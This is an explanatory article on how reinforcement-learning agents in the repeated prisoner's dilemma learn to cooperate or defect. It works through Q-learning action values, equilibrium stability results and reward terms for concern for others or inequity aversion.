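# How learning agents come to cooperate or defect, and how a value function can hold that choice

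## The dilemma, the learning agent and its value function

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if everyone does so. Overfishing is a familiar example. A participant cooperates by giving up some private gain for the joint benefit, and defects by taking that gain and leaving the others worse off. Economists and biologists have studied this choice for decades. Computer scientists study it in programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Nobody tells these programs to cooperate or defect, yet some learn to cooperate with certain partners or in certain circumstances and to defect otherwise. There are several competing explanations of how a program learns this choice and which part of the program then holds it.

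"Cooperate" is a neutral term here. Two petrol stations that both keep their prices high are cooperating in the technical sense, even though their customers pay more. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) cites a study of Germany's petrol market, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. In that study, profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted the tools.

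### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard miniature of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker later gave it its name by retelling it as a story of two prisoners, each of whom can stay silent or testify against the other. Stripped of the story, it has two players who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs for every worked example from here on:

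| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4 each | agent 0, co-player 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, co-player 0 | 1 each |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (4); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. The repeated game usually adds the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation.

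In a single round, the agent does better by defecting, whatever the co-player does. If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the co-player. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Each player then gets 1, whereas each would get 4 if both cooperated.

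In an early test of the game, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a hundred rounds. The two often cooperated, although theory predicted that they would defect. When John Nash heard the results, he remarked that rational behaviour in a hundred rounds need not be rational in one.

### Why repetition changes the answer

When the same two players meet repeatedly, defecting now can reduce a player's later rewards. How much this matters depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the next round's reward relative to this round's. A payoff of 4 is worth 4γ now if it comes in the next round, 4γ² if it comes in the round after that, and so on. One can also read γ as the probability that another round will follow, so at γ = 0.9 the players can expect about ten rounds in total.

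Suppose the co-player uses a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. An agent that always cooperates with this partner gets 4 in every round, for a discounted sum of 4/(1 − γ). An agent that defects at once gets 5, then 1 in every later round, for a sum of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating gives the larger sum whenever γ is above 1/4. At γ = 0.9, cooperating gives 40 and defecting gives 14. At γ = 0.1, the sums are about 4.4 and 5.1, so the agent should defect at once. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, give the threshold for any payoffs as (T − R)/(T − P).

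The general result behind this example is the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, an endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium for every feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that for two players this remains true even if every threat must be one that the punisher would want to carry out. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent mutual defection meets this condition and can sustain outcomes that both players prefer to mutual defection, an idea that Fudenberg and Maskin trace to James Friedman. Mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single round, so neither player has a reason to break off the punishment alone.

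With these payoffs, the theorem allows any feasible outcome that gives both players more than 1 a round on average. One is full cooperation, which gives each player 4. In another, both players cooperate in half the rounds and the same player defects on a cooperating partner in the other half, for averages of 4.5 and 2. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Because the theory allows all of these outcomes, it cannot be used to predict which one a pair of learning agents will reach, and this is a large part of why people run experiments.

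The argument also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they do know, both defect in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Then nothing done in the second-to-last round can affect the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, Fudenberg and Maskin describe work by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson in which a small probability that the co-player is "irrational" in the right way can be enough to sustain cooperation through most of a long but finite game, because each player then has a reputation to protect.

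### Five strategies

Much of the research restricts players to memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, and a player can respond to each with one of two moves, so there are sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. Five of them come up often. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the last column shows what happens when two copies of a strategy play each other and one defects once by accident.

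| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the co-player defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected | Two copies after one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | cooperation resumes at once |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | (already defecting) |
| Tit for tat | C | D | C | D | they exploit each other in turn, 2.5 a round each |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | both defect forever |
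| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | one round of mutual defection, then cooperation |

Tit for tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift also need an opening move, and the usual one is to cooperate.

A player who defects against always cooperate gets 5 every round. Tit for tat copies the co-player's last move. It is the most famous of the five because it won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, where Anatol Rapoport had entered it. Its weakness is that when two tit for tat players meet, a single mistaken defection makes them retaliate in turn indefinitely.

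Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a high payoff (5 or 4) and changes it after a low one (1 or 0). As its row in the table shows, it therefore cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. It recovers from a slip in two rounds, but it does badly against a constant defector. It cooperates every second round, so its payoff alternates between 0 and 1 while the defector's alternates between 5 and 1. Another fault is that if it accidentally defects against a constant cooperator, it receives 5 and so keeps defecting indefinitely.

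### What a learning agent keeps

For each of these strategies, a programmer writes down the row and the program follows it without learning, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn its own row.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Murphy (2024) describes a loop in which an agent in some state takes an action and the environment responds with a new observation. The reward is a number that scores the action taken in that state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and the goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a memory-one agent's state is the outcome of the previous round, its actions are C and D, and its reward is one of the four payoffs. The agent doesn't need to know the payoff table, because it can learn what an action is worth by taking it.

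A value function helps an agent choose actions by estimating the total future reward, discounted by γ, that the agent can expect. The state value is the total it can expect from a situation if it follows its policy. The action value, or Q-value, is the total it can expect if it takes a given action in that situation and follows the policy afterwards.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 faces the grim-trigger partner again, in a round that follows mutual cooperation. If the agent cooperates now and in every later round, it earns 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8, so the action value of C is 8. If it defects, it earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, so the action value of D is 5 + 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 6. The action-value gap, which is the value of C minus the value of D, is therefore 2. At γ = 0.1 the gap would be about −0.7. An agent that always picks the action with the higher value cooperates when the gap is positive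 and defects when it is negative. A memory-one agent has one gap for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, so its eight action values determine its whole strategy.

### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning is the simplest widely used method for estimating those eight numbers. The agent starts with some guess for each and corrects one entry after every round:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

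Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it got, s′ its new state, and max Q(s′, ·) the higher of its two current estimates for s′. The sum r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) is a new estimate of the action's value, which combines the reward just received with an existing estimate of later rewards. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate.

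Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, and the co-player plays grim trigger. After mutual cooperation, the agent's entries are 8 for C, which is correct, and 8.5 for D, which is too high. The agent therefore defects, receives 5, and moves to the state "I defected, the co-player cooperated". Its higher entry there is 2, the correct value of mutual defection from then on. The new estimate for D is 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the error is 6 − 8.5 = −2.5. Multiplying the error by α gives −0.25, which lowers the entry for D to 8.25.

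That is still above 8, so the agent will make the same mistake the next time it gets the chance, which against grim trigger means in a new game. A second correction brings the entry to 8.025 and a third to about 7.82. Now C has the higher value and the agent cooperates. The estimate of 7.82 is still far from the true 6, but an agent that always takes the action with the higher value gets no further chance to correct it. The error doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, which depends only on which entry is higher. Such errors can hide something important, though, so most Q-learners explore by taking the action with the lower value with a small probability ε.

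*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that in an environment that stays the same, the method's estimates almost surely converge to the true optimal values if the agent explores enough and its learning rate shrinks suitably over time. When there are too many states for a table, programmers replace the table with a neural network that computes approximate action values, an approach called deep Q-learning.

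Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the expected reward, instead of deriving actions from values. Actor-critic methods combine a policy (the actor), which chooses the actions, with a value function (the critic), whose estimates guide the changes to the policy.

### When the co-player learns too

The guarantee for Q-learning assumes that the environment does not change, and a co-player that is also learning violates this assumption. Usui and Ueda make the general point that with several learners, each faces a non-stationary environment, and the standard application of reinforcement learning to games fails.

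In the running example, with a grim-trigger partner and γ = 0.5, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 8 and defecting is worth 6. If the partner then learns to always defect, cooperating brings 0 in this round and at most 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of at most 1, while defecting brings a total of 2. Defecting is now the better choice, but the agent's table still holds the values 8 and 7.82, which it learned while the partner played grim trigger. By the time the agent has corrected them, the partner may have changed again.

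There is also no longer one policy that is best against every co-player. Against always cooperate or always defect, the best reply is to defect. Against grim trigger, a patient agent should cooperate. The co-player's policy in turn depends on its experience, including the agent's own behaviour, so an agent that defects may be teaching its partner to defect. The Q-learning update has no term for this effect and treats the co-player's behaviour as part of the environment. Researchers call an agent that learns this way a naive learner.

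Theorists make the problem tractable by limiting how the players' strategies can change. Usui and Ueda let the two players take turns learning, so that each learns against a partner whose strategy is fixed. Bertrand and colleagues use self-play, in which the agent plays a copy of itself and both use the same table of values. Bertrand and colleagues stress that learning can still settle at more than one equilibrium, a difficulty already suggested by the folk theorem and not removed by either method. These equilibria have very different amounts of cooperation, so the outcome depends on the path the learning takes.

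### What "meta-strategy" means

Here, a meta-strategy is a rule for choosing whether to cooperate or defect based on what the agent has seen. Tit for tat is about the simplest example. "Always defect" is a meta-strategy only trivially, since it ignores everything the agent has seen. A programmer may write the rule, or an agent may learn it. The rule may set a single move or, in games where cooperating takes many moves, a whole way of behaving.

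The word also has other senses. In Axelrod, a software library for running prisoner's dilemma tournaments, a "meta player" has a team of other strategies and uses their proposed moves to choose its own. One version follows the majority, another keeps a running score of how each member would have done and copies the current leader, and a third picks a member at random. One of the library's players comes close to the sense used here. Its team consists of detectors for exploitable patterns in the co-player's moves, and it defects as soon as any detector finds one. In empirical game theory, where researchers train a collection of policies and tabulate how each does against the others, a meta-strategy is a set of probabilities for choosing among those policies. In some work on agents that learn against other learners, the term means a rule for changing one's policy between stretches of play.

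### Where the choice might be held

The simplest possibility is that the choice lies in the action values. For each outcome it can remember, the agent keeps one value for cooperating (C) and one for defecting (D), and it cooperates wherever C has the higher value. The choice might instead lie in the reward, if a designer adds a term for what other agents receive and ordinary learning then favours cooperation. An agent might also learn a cooperative policy and a non-cooperative one, with the choice held in a switch between them. A more far-sighted agent could value whole policies by the reward each would bring as all the agents go on learning. Or the agent might infer from its co-player's behaviour what sort of partner it has and act accordingly.

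## The choice held in action values for each remembered outcome

An agent that remembers only the last round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma keeps eight action values. The case for this account is that the right eight values are enough for the agent to keep cooperating with a willing partner, retaliate when the partner defects, and return to cooperation afterwards. The agent needs no concern for the partner's payoff and no separate part that decides when to cooperate. It does need to remember the last round, because an agent without that memory has only two action values and can't respond to what the partner just did.

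Sandholm and Crites (1996) began this line of work in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They chose Q-learning because it needs no model of its environment and can learn during play, which suits a repeated game against an unknown opponent. They used the players' previous moves as the agent's state, and tried both tables and very small recurrent networks (neural networks that carry information forward from earlier rounds). Reliable cooperation was hard to get, especially with the networks. Theorists have since worked out which tables can sustain cooperation, and the starting conditions a pair of learners needs to reach one.

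### Reading a strategy off the table

An agent that takes the higher-valued action in each row of its table follows one of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, so two such agents have 256 possible combinations of strategies. Two tables with very different numbers can encode the same strategy.

These are the action values at a discount factor of 0.9 when both players use the same strategy and neither explores. They come from Usui and Ueda's general formulas, with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. Each cell gives the value of cooperating, then the value of defecting.

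| Last round | Both play win-stay, lose-shift | Both play grim trigger | Both always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 40 / 38.3 | 40 / 14 | 9 / 10 |
| Only the co-player defected | 33.3 / 37 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 |
| Only the agent defected | 33.3 / 37 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 |
| Both defected | 40 / 38.3 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation earns 4 in every round, for a discounted total of 40. If it defects instead, it earns 5, then both players defect for a round and earn 1 each, and then both cooperate for good. The discounted total is then 5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 40 = 38.3.

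After a one-sided defection, the partner is about to defect. If the agent defects too, it gets 1 and cooperation resumes, for a value of 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37. If it cooperates, it gets 0 in another one-sided defection, and the players must still go through a round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes, for a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 40 = 33.3. The agent retaliates simply because 37 is more than 33.3, and it makes peace simply because 40 is more than 38.3 in the bottom row.

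When both always defect, the agent's actions don't affect the partner. Defecting earns the agent 1 a round, or 10 in total, and cooperating once lowers that total by 1.

An agent with the win-stay, lose-shift table responds to its partner quickly by changing rows and slowly by changing its values. After a one-sided defection, the agent is in a row where defecting has the higher value, so it defects at once, without learning anything. The values change more slowly. Suppose the partner switches to constant defection and the learning rate is 0.1. After mutual defection, the agent cooperates and gets 0. Its new row is worth 37, so the new estimate for cooperating is 0.9 × 37 = 33.3, and the entry drops from 40 to 39.33. Two more such losses over the next four rounds bring the entry below 38.3, the value for defecting, so the agent now defects after mutual defection as well. Defecting also brings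 far less than its estimated value, so the agent switches between the two actions for a while as both entries fall, over hundreds of rounds, towards 10, the value of constant defection. By then, the same learning rule with the same eight entries has produced cooperation with one partner and defection with another.

### Three tables that support themselves

Usui and Ueda test which of the sixteen strategies remain stable when both players learn. For each strategy, they assume the co-player follows it, compute the agent's optimal action values against it, and check whether choosing the higher-valued action after each remembered outcome produces the same strategy. If it does, neither player has anything further to learn.

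Always cooperate fails at once, because the best reply to it is to defect. Tit for tat fails for a less obvious reason. A tit for tat partner copies the agent's last move, so the rows "both cooperated" and "only the co-player defected" have identical values: the agent cooperated in both, and the partner will cooperate next. At a discount factor of 0.9 those values are 40 for cooperating and 37.4 for defecting. The agent should therefore cooperate in both rows, whereas tit for tat defects in the second. In fact the best reply to tit for tat here is always cooperate, and the best reply to that is always defect. (With these payoffs there is one exception, a discount factor of exactly 1/4, at which the two actions tie.)

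Always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are the only three that reproduce themselves over a range of discount factors. Always defect does so at any discount factor, and grim trigger does so above the 1/4 derived earlier. For win-stay, lose-shift, compare the two streams of reward after mutual cooperation. They differ only in the first two rounds, where cooperating brings R and then R again, while defecting brings T and then P. The gap between the two action values is therefore

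γ(R − P) − (T − R)

and it is positive when γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/3 here. The row for mutual defection has the same gap. After a one-sided defection, defecting is ahead by (P − S) + γ(R − P), which is always positive, so those two rows impose no condition. If T + P is as large as 2R, the threshold reaches 1 and no amount of patience is enough, because one round of mutual defection is then too mild a punishment.

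Usui and Ueda, as well as Bertrand and colleagues, point out that these three strategies are also subgame perfect equilibria. This means that after any history of play, each player would want to follow the strategy from there on, which is not true of tit for tat. The retaliation in a table like the first one is therefore credible in the ordinary game-theoretic sense, although the agent has never reasoned about threats.

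Usui and Ueda's players take turns learning, whereas *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) studies players who learn at the same time. It relates their rates of cooperation to an evolutionary model of how grim trigger spreads. When both players learn at once, they may leave an equilibrium they have reached.

### Why the smallest gap matters

An equilibrium can be fragile even when the discount factor is well above its threshold. For win-stay, lose-shift, the threshold is 1/3. At a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 8 and defecting is worth 7.5. If the partner then defects once by accident, the agent gets 0 and moves to a row worth 5, so the new estimate for cooperating is 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for cooperating falls from 8 to 7.45. That is below the value of defecting, so the agent will defect the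 next time it is in the mutual cooperation row. At a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is 1.7, and it would take three slips close together to reverse the order.

Meylahn and Schäfer build a theory on this kind of fragility in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (July 2026). They have in mind pricing algorithms, which must keep exploring to keep up with a changing market. With constant exploration and a constant learning rate, the agents drift indefinitely from one pair of strategies to another, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure cooperation by the share of time the agents spend in cooperative pairs.

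To leave an equilibrium, an agent must come to prefer the other action in at least one row. The likeliest place is the row with the smallest action-value gap. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore compare the smallest gap of win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap of always defect, and predict that cooperation will dominate when the first is larger. Without exploration the gap for always defect is P − S in every row. Setting γ(R − P) − (T − R) above P − S gives

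γ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P)

which is 2/3 with the running payoffs. Between 1/3 and 2/3, then, mutual win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, but mutual defection should be harder to dislodge. At 0.9 the smallest gaps are 1.7 and 1, and cooperation should win.

Exploration raises the bar. In their model an agent makes a random move with probability ε, so it takes the lower-valued action in a fraction ε/2 of rounds. The condition becomes

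γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)])

With the running payoffs and ε = 0.1, cooperation requires a discount factor of about 0.85. The required value rises to 0.98 at ε = 0.15 and is above 1 at ε = 0.2, so no agent could be patient enough. Continued cooperation becomes less valuable because even a partner whose policy is to cooperate keeps interrupting it with accidental defections.

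### The test in simulation

Meylahn and Schäfer fixed T at 1 and S at 0. They varied the other two payoffs, the discount factor from 0.55 to 0.85, and the learning and exploration rates from 0.1 to 0.2, which gave 13,680 settings. In each setting they ran ten pairs of agents for 200 million rounds, for a total of about 136,000 runs. Of the ten runs in each setting, one began with every value at the maximum, one with every value at the minimum, three with the values of the three equilibria, and five with random values.

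They then treated the formula as a yes-or-no prediction of whether cooperative strategies would take up more than half the time, and scored it by macro F1. This measure penalises missed cases and false alarms for each outcome, then averages the two scores. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. They report scores of 0.85 to 0.95. Shifting the boundary in either direction made the predictions worse, which is good evidence that the formula puts the boundary in the right place and doesn't merely separate easy cases.

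The score depends on what counts as cooperation, however. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill more than half the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Part of the drop arises because slips limit mutual cooperation even between win-stay, lose-shift players. If each slips in 5% of rounds, both cooperate in only about 82% of rounds, and if each slips in 10%, the figure is 67%. The scores rose to between 0.7 and 0.9 when measured against what win-stay, lose-shift would achieve under the same noise. The rest of the drop comes from one-sided outcomes, which are common near the boundary. Each agent exploits the other about as often as it is exploited, so both still average more than they would under mutual defection. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore interpret their boundary as the point where defection stops dominating,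 a weaker claim than saying that full cooperation begins there.

Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if the learning rate is small enough, the agents will return repeatedly, from any start, to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. They conjecture that the share of time spent at each pair then settles to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the start. Simulations support this, but one condition in the intended proof remains unverified. The boundary is a heuristic. It ignores the size of the fluctuations in the values, and they acknowledge that this size differs between equilibria because the rewards differ.

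The proof also doesn't cover the learning rates used in the simulations. It sets an explicit upper limit on the learning rate, which is below 0.0004 even with the most favourable values from the paper's grid. The simulated agents learned at rates of 0.1 and above. The theorem may well hold beyond the conditions its proof requires, but for now the boundary's success in the simulations is an empirical finding.

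Grim trigger is another sign that the smallest gap doesn't fully explain stability. Its smallest gap without exploration is 1, the same as for always defect, yet it hardly ever appeared in the simulations, while always defect was very common. The boundary was not meant to cover that comparison, but a complete theory of stability would have to explain the difference.

### How the values get there

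Bertrand and colleagues prove that two agents that begin by defecting can arrive at the cooperative table in self-play with a shared table. The simplest version of this result has no exploration, but it needs optimistic starting values, meaning values higher than the agents' early experience will justify.

This example uses the running payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. The table's initial values after mutual defection are 15 for cooperating and 20 for defecting, and after mutual cooperation they are 30 and 35. Defecting also has the higher value in the two rows where only one player cooperated, so the strategy is to always defect. Play begins with mutual defection as the remembered outcome.

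1. Both players defect and get 1 a round. The entry for defecting sinks from 20 towards 10, the true value of constant defection, and after about 70 rounds it passes 15. Cooperating now has the higher value in that row.
2. Both players cooperate after mutual defection, but they still defect after mutual cooperation, where the entry for defecting is 35. They alternate between the two outcomes. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only 24.2 if the alternation continues, so its entry sinks from 35 and eventually passes 30.
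3. Both players now cooperate after mutual cooperation too. That completes win-stay, lose-shift, and the entry for cooperating climbs from 30 to its true value of 40.

In each of the first two steps, the agents switch actions because the value of their current action falls below the optimistic starting value of the untried alternative. The theorem's conditions ensure that these switches happen in the right order. If the entry for cooperating after mutual defection had started below 10, the agents would have defected forever. If the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below 24.2, they would have kept alternating, with an average reward of 2.5 a round.

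Bertrand and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that explore, which holds with high probability when the exploration and learning rates are small. It guarantees only that the agents reach either the win-stay, lose-shift policy or the lose-shift policy, both of which they count as cooperative. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, with 100 runs for each pair of rates, small rates made cooperation more likely, and cooperation never appeared at an exploration rate of 0.2.

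Bertrand and colleagues suggest that an agent can get optimistic values by learning first from random play, without anyone setting them by hand. In every row of the running example, a partner who cooperates half the time makes defecting worth 30 and cooperating worth 29, far above their values of 10 and 9 under mutual defection. This pretraining only approximates the conditions of the theorem, but it also worked with deep Q-learning. They trained a small neural network against a random player for 500 iterations, then against itself while gradually reducing exploration. The network switched from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift at around iteration 6,000.

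The weak point is the shared table. When one player's preferred action changes, so does the other's, in the same round, so neither is left cooperating alone with a defector. Bertrand and colleagues say that their proof depends on this. Meylahn and Schäfer's agents have separate tables, as do those in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), where all entries begin near zero.

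Ding and colleagues vary the learning rate, which they treat as the inverse of memory because a high rate overwrites old experience quickly, and the discount factor, which represents foresight. Agents with long memory and long foresight coordinate on something like win-stay, lose-shift and cooperate at a high level. As memory weakens and foresight shortens, the agents fail to predict each other's moves, and always defect takes over. Before it does, the agents become tolerant of being exploited, and the table row for "only the co-player defected" no longer favours retaliation. Ding and colleagues suggest that this tolerance, which might seem to favour cooperation, could serve as an early warning that cooperation is about to collapse.

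Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, divide these results into three regions: high cooperation, full defection, and more modest cooperation among agents that have long memory but are short-sighted. An account based on equilibrium values has trouble explaining the third region, because a sufficiently short-sighted agent has no cooperative equilibrium. Something in the learning process must be supporting the cooperation there.

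### What the eight numbers leave out

The final table can depend heavily on its starting values. In the three-step route above, the players always make the same move, so one-sided outcomes never occur and their entries are never updated. Bertrand and colleagues are right to call the result win-stay, lose-shift, but the agents learn only half of that strategy, which is to cooperate after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. The other half, defecting after a one-sided outcome, comes from the always-defect table they started with.

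Exploration corrects this slowly. When two win-stay, lose-shift players explore at a rate of 0.01, the rate Zheng and colleagues give for Ding's experiments, a one-sided defection occurs in about 1% of rounds. An agent then takes the lower-valued action once in 200 times, so it tries cooperating after a one-sided defection in about one round out of 20,000. The learned value in such an entry can stay far from the theoretical one for a very long time. An observer who judged the stability of the agent's cooperation from the gaps between action values in its table could be badly wrong, even after reading the strategy correctly.

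More exploration would fix the entries sooner, but it also undermines cooperation, as the formula with ε showed. But Meylahn and Schäfer found that with low learning and exploration rates, runs from different starting values could still be spending their time in different strategies after 200 million rounds. They had to exclude those settings from the main test, and when they tried their formula on two of them, its score fell to between 0.82 and 0.85. High discount factors caused similar trouble, because the estimates fluctuate more as the factor approaches 1. So the low rates and high discount factors that favour cooperation in theory also make it hard to tell whether the agents have finished learning.

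The state space is also tiny. An agent that remembers two rounds has 16 rows, 32 values and 65,536 possible strategies. With three rounds it has 64 rows and too many strategies to check one at a time, the method Usui and Ueda used. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) extends the search for equilibria to two rounds. Larger tables seem to be worth having, since Zheng and colleagues describe work that used multi-agent learning to find a two-round strategy, "memory-two bilateral reciprocity", that outperforms most known strategies in pairwise play.

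The designer decides what goes into the state, and Zheng and colleagues stress how much this choice matters. An agent that records only its own last move can't respond to its partner, while one that records too much may never visit most of its rows often enough to learn their values. The eight-value agent doesn't record who its partner is. If it meets a cooperator and a defector in turn, it must relearn its values at each change or rely on what one remembered round reveals. Its table also depends on "cooperate" being a single move with its own column. When cooperating takes a long series of actions, such as leaving enough fish in the sea for others, the table has a value for each action but none for cooperation as a whole.

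## The choice put into the reward as concern for others

The Q-learners described so far cooperated only if they were patient, explored little and began with suitable values. Their reward counted only their own payoff, so the partner's later moves had to make up for what they lost by cooperating. A designer can remove most of these conditions by adding a social preference, a term in the agent's reward that depends on what others receive. The learning rule stays the same, but the value function then rates cooperation above defection because the total it estimates includes this term.

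The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut describe people in much the same way in their interdependence theory, which *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) draws on. In this theory, people act on an "effective matrix", which lists how much each person values the game's possible outcomes, rather than on the payoffs set by the rules (the "given matrix"). A move that looks irrational in the given matrix can therefore be a best reply in the effective one.

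### How much concern is enough

Suppose the agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times the co-player's. The prisoner's dilemma then looks like this to the agent:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4 + 4w | 5w |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 4 + 4w > 5. Against a defector, it is better when 5w > 1 + w. Both conditions simplify to w > 1/4, because with these payoffs cooperating always lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 4. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector, and the two can differ.

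At w = 0.5, cooperating brings 1 more than defecting in the current round, whatever the co-player does. The agent needs no patience, since the action-value gap is 1 even at a discount factor of zero. It needs no memory either, so two action values can replace the eight. (A designer can also add the concern term to the action values and leave the reward alone.)

The same arithmetic makes this agent exploitable. Against a constant defector, at a discount factor of 0.9, it values cooperating at 25, all of which comes from the defector's gains, and defecting at 24. It therefore cooperates forever and receives a payoff of 0 in every round. A selfish learner that meets such an agent has no incentive to stop defecting.

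### Recognising a defector is not enough

An agent with concern for others might protect itself by working out what sort of partner it has. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested concern and prediction separately. In active inference, an agent chooses actions to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In this study, that amounts to maximising expected payoff, with a bonus in some versions for learning about the partner. The agent's objective weights its own payoff by 1 − λ and its partner's by λ. A λ of 0.2 therefore gives the partner's payoff a quarter of the weight of the agent's own, which is the same as a w of 1/4.

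Two agents with λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. When one of them met a selfish agent, it kept cooperating while the partner defected, and it earned 4.99 less per round, out of a possible 5. It updated its estimates of the partner's readiness to cooperate throughout, but these couldn't protect it because nothing in its objective made its concern depend on the partner's behavior.

In this study the payoff for mutual cooperation is 3 instead of 4, which separates the two thresholds. Cooperating with a defector is worthwhile above λ = 0.2, but cooperating with a cooperator only above 0.4. At λ = 0.3, an agent that predicted its partner perfectly would cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, the reverse of tit for tat.

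Prediction produced no mutual cooperation without concern for the partner, but it helped when the agent had a little concern. When the partner's λ was fixed at 0.7 and the agent's was 0.4, learning about the partner raised mutual cooperation from about 47% to 53% of rounds, the largest gain in that comparison. Albarracin and colleagues call the effect modest, but it was much larger when both agents were learning and had the same λ. With λ at 0.4 for both, mutual cooperation rose from 28.5% to 53%. The exact levels are uncertain because the paper reports conflicting figures for the same settings. With the partner at 0.7, the agent at 0.2 and no learning, it reports 1.8% mutual cooperation in one analysis and 49% in another.

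The result for selfish agents is also limited, because the agents in that comparison planned only one round ahead. In a single round, a selfish agent should defect whatever it predicts its partner will do. If it looked two rounds ahead and knew that its partner played tit for tat, it could expect 3 + 5 = 8 from cooperating and then defecting, against 5 + 1 = 6 from defecting twice, so it would cooperate now. In the study's own tests with tit for tat at λ = 0.3, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation from 47% to 95%. Concern thus substitutes for foresight here, and the study doesn't establish that cooperation is impossible without concern.

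### Inequity aversion and the Cleanup game

A designer can make concern conditional by having the reward depend on the difference between payoffs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took such a rule from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With two players, the agent's reward is

own payoff − α × (the co-player's lead) − β × (the agent's lead)

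where a lead counts as zero for whoever is behind. With more players, each penalty is an average over the others. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt.

In the running example, mutual cooperation still brings 4 and mutual defection 1, since nobody is ahead. Exploiting a cooperator now brings 5 − 5β, which is less than 4 once β exceeds 1/5. Cooperating with a defector brings −5α, which is never better than the 1 from defecting. The agent therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. This protects it from exploitation but also makes mutual defection an equilibrium again, so two such agents that begin by defecting have no immediate reason to stop.

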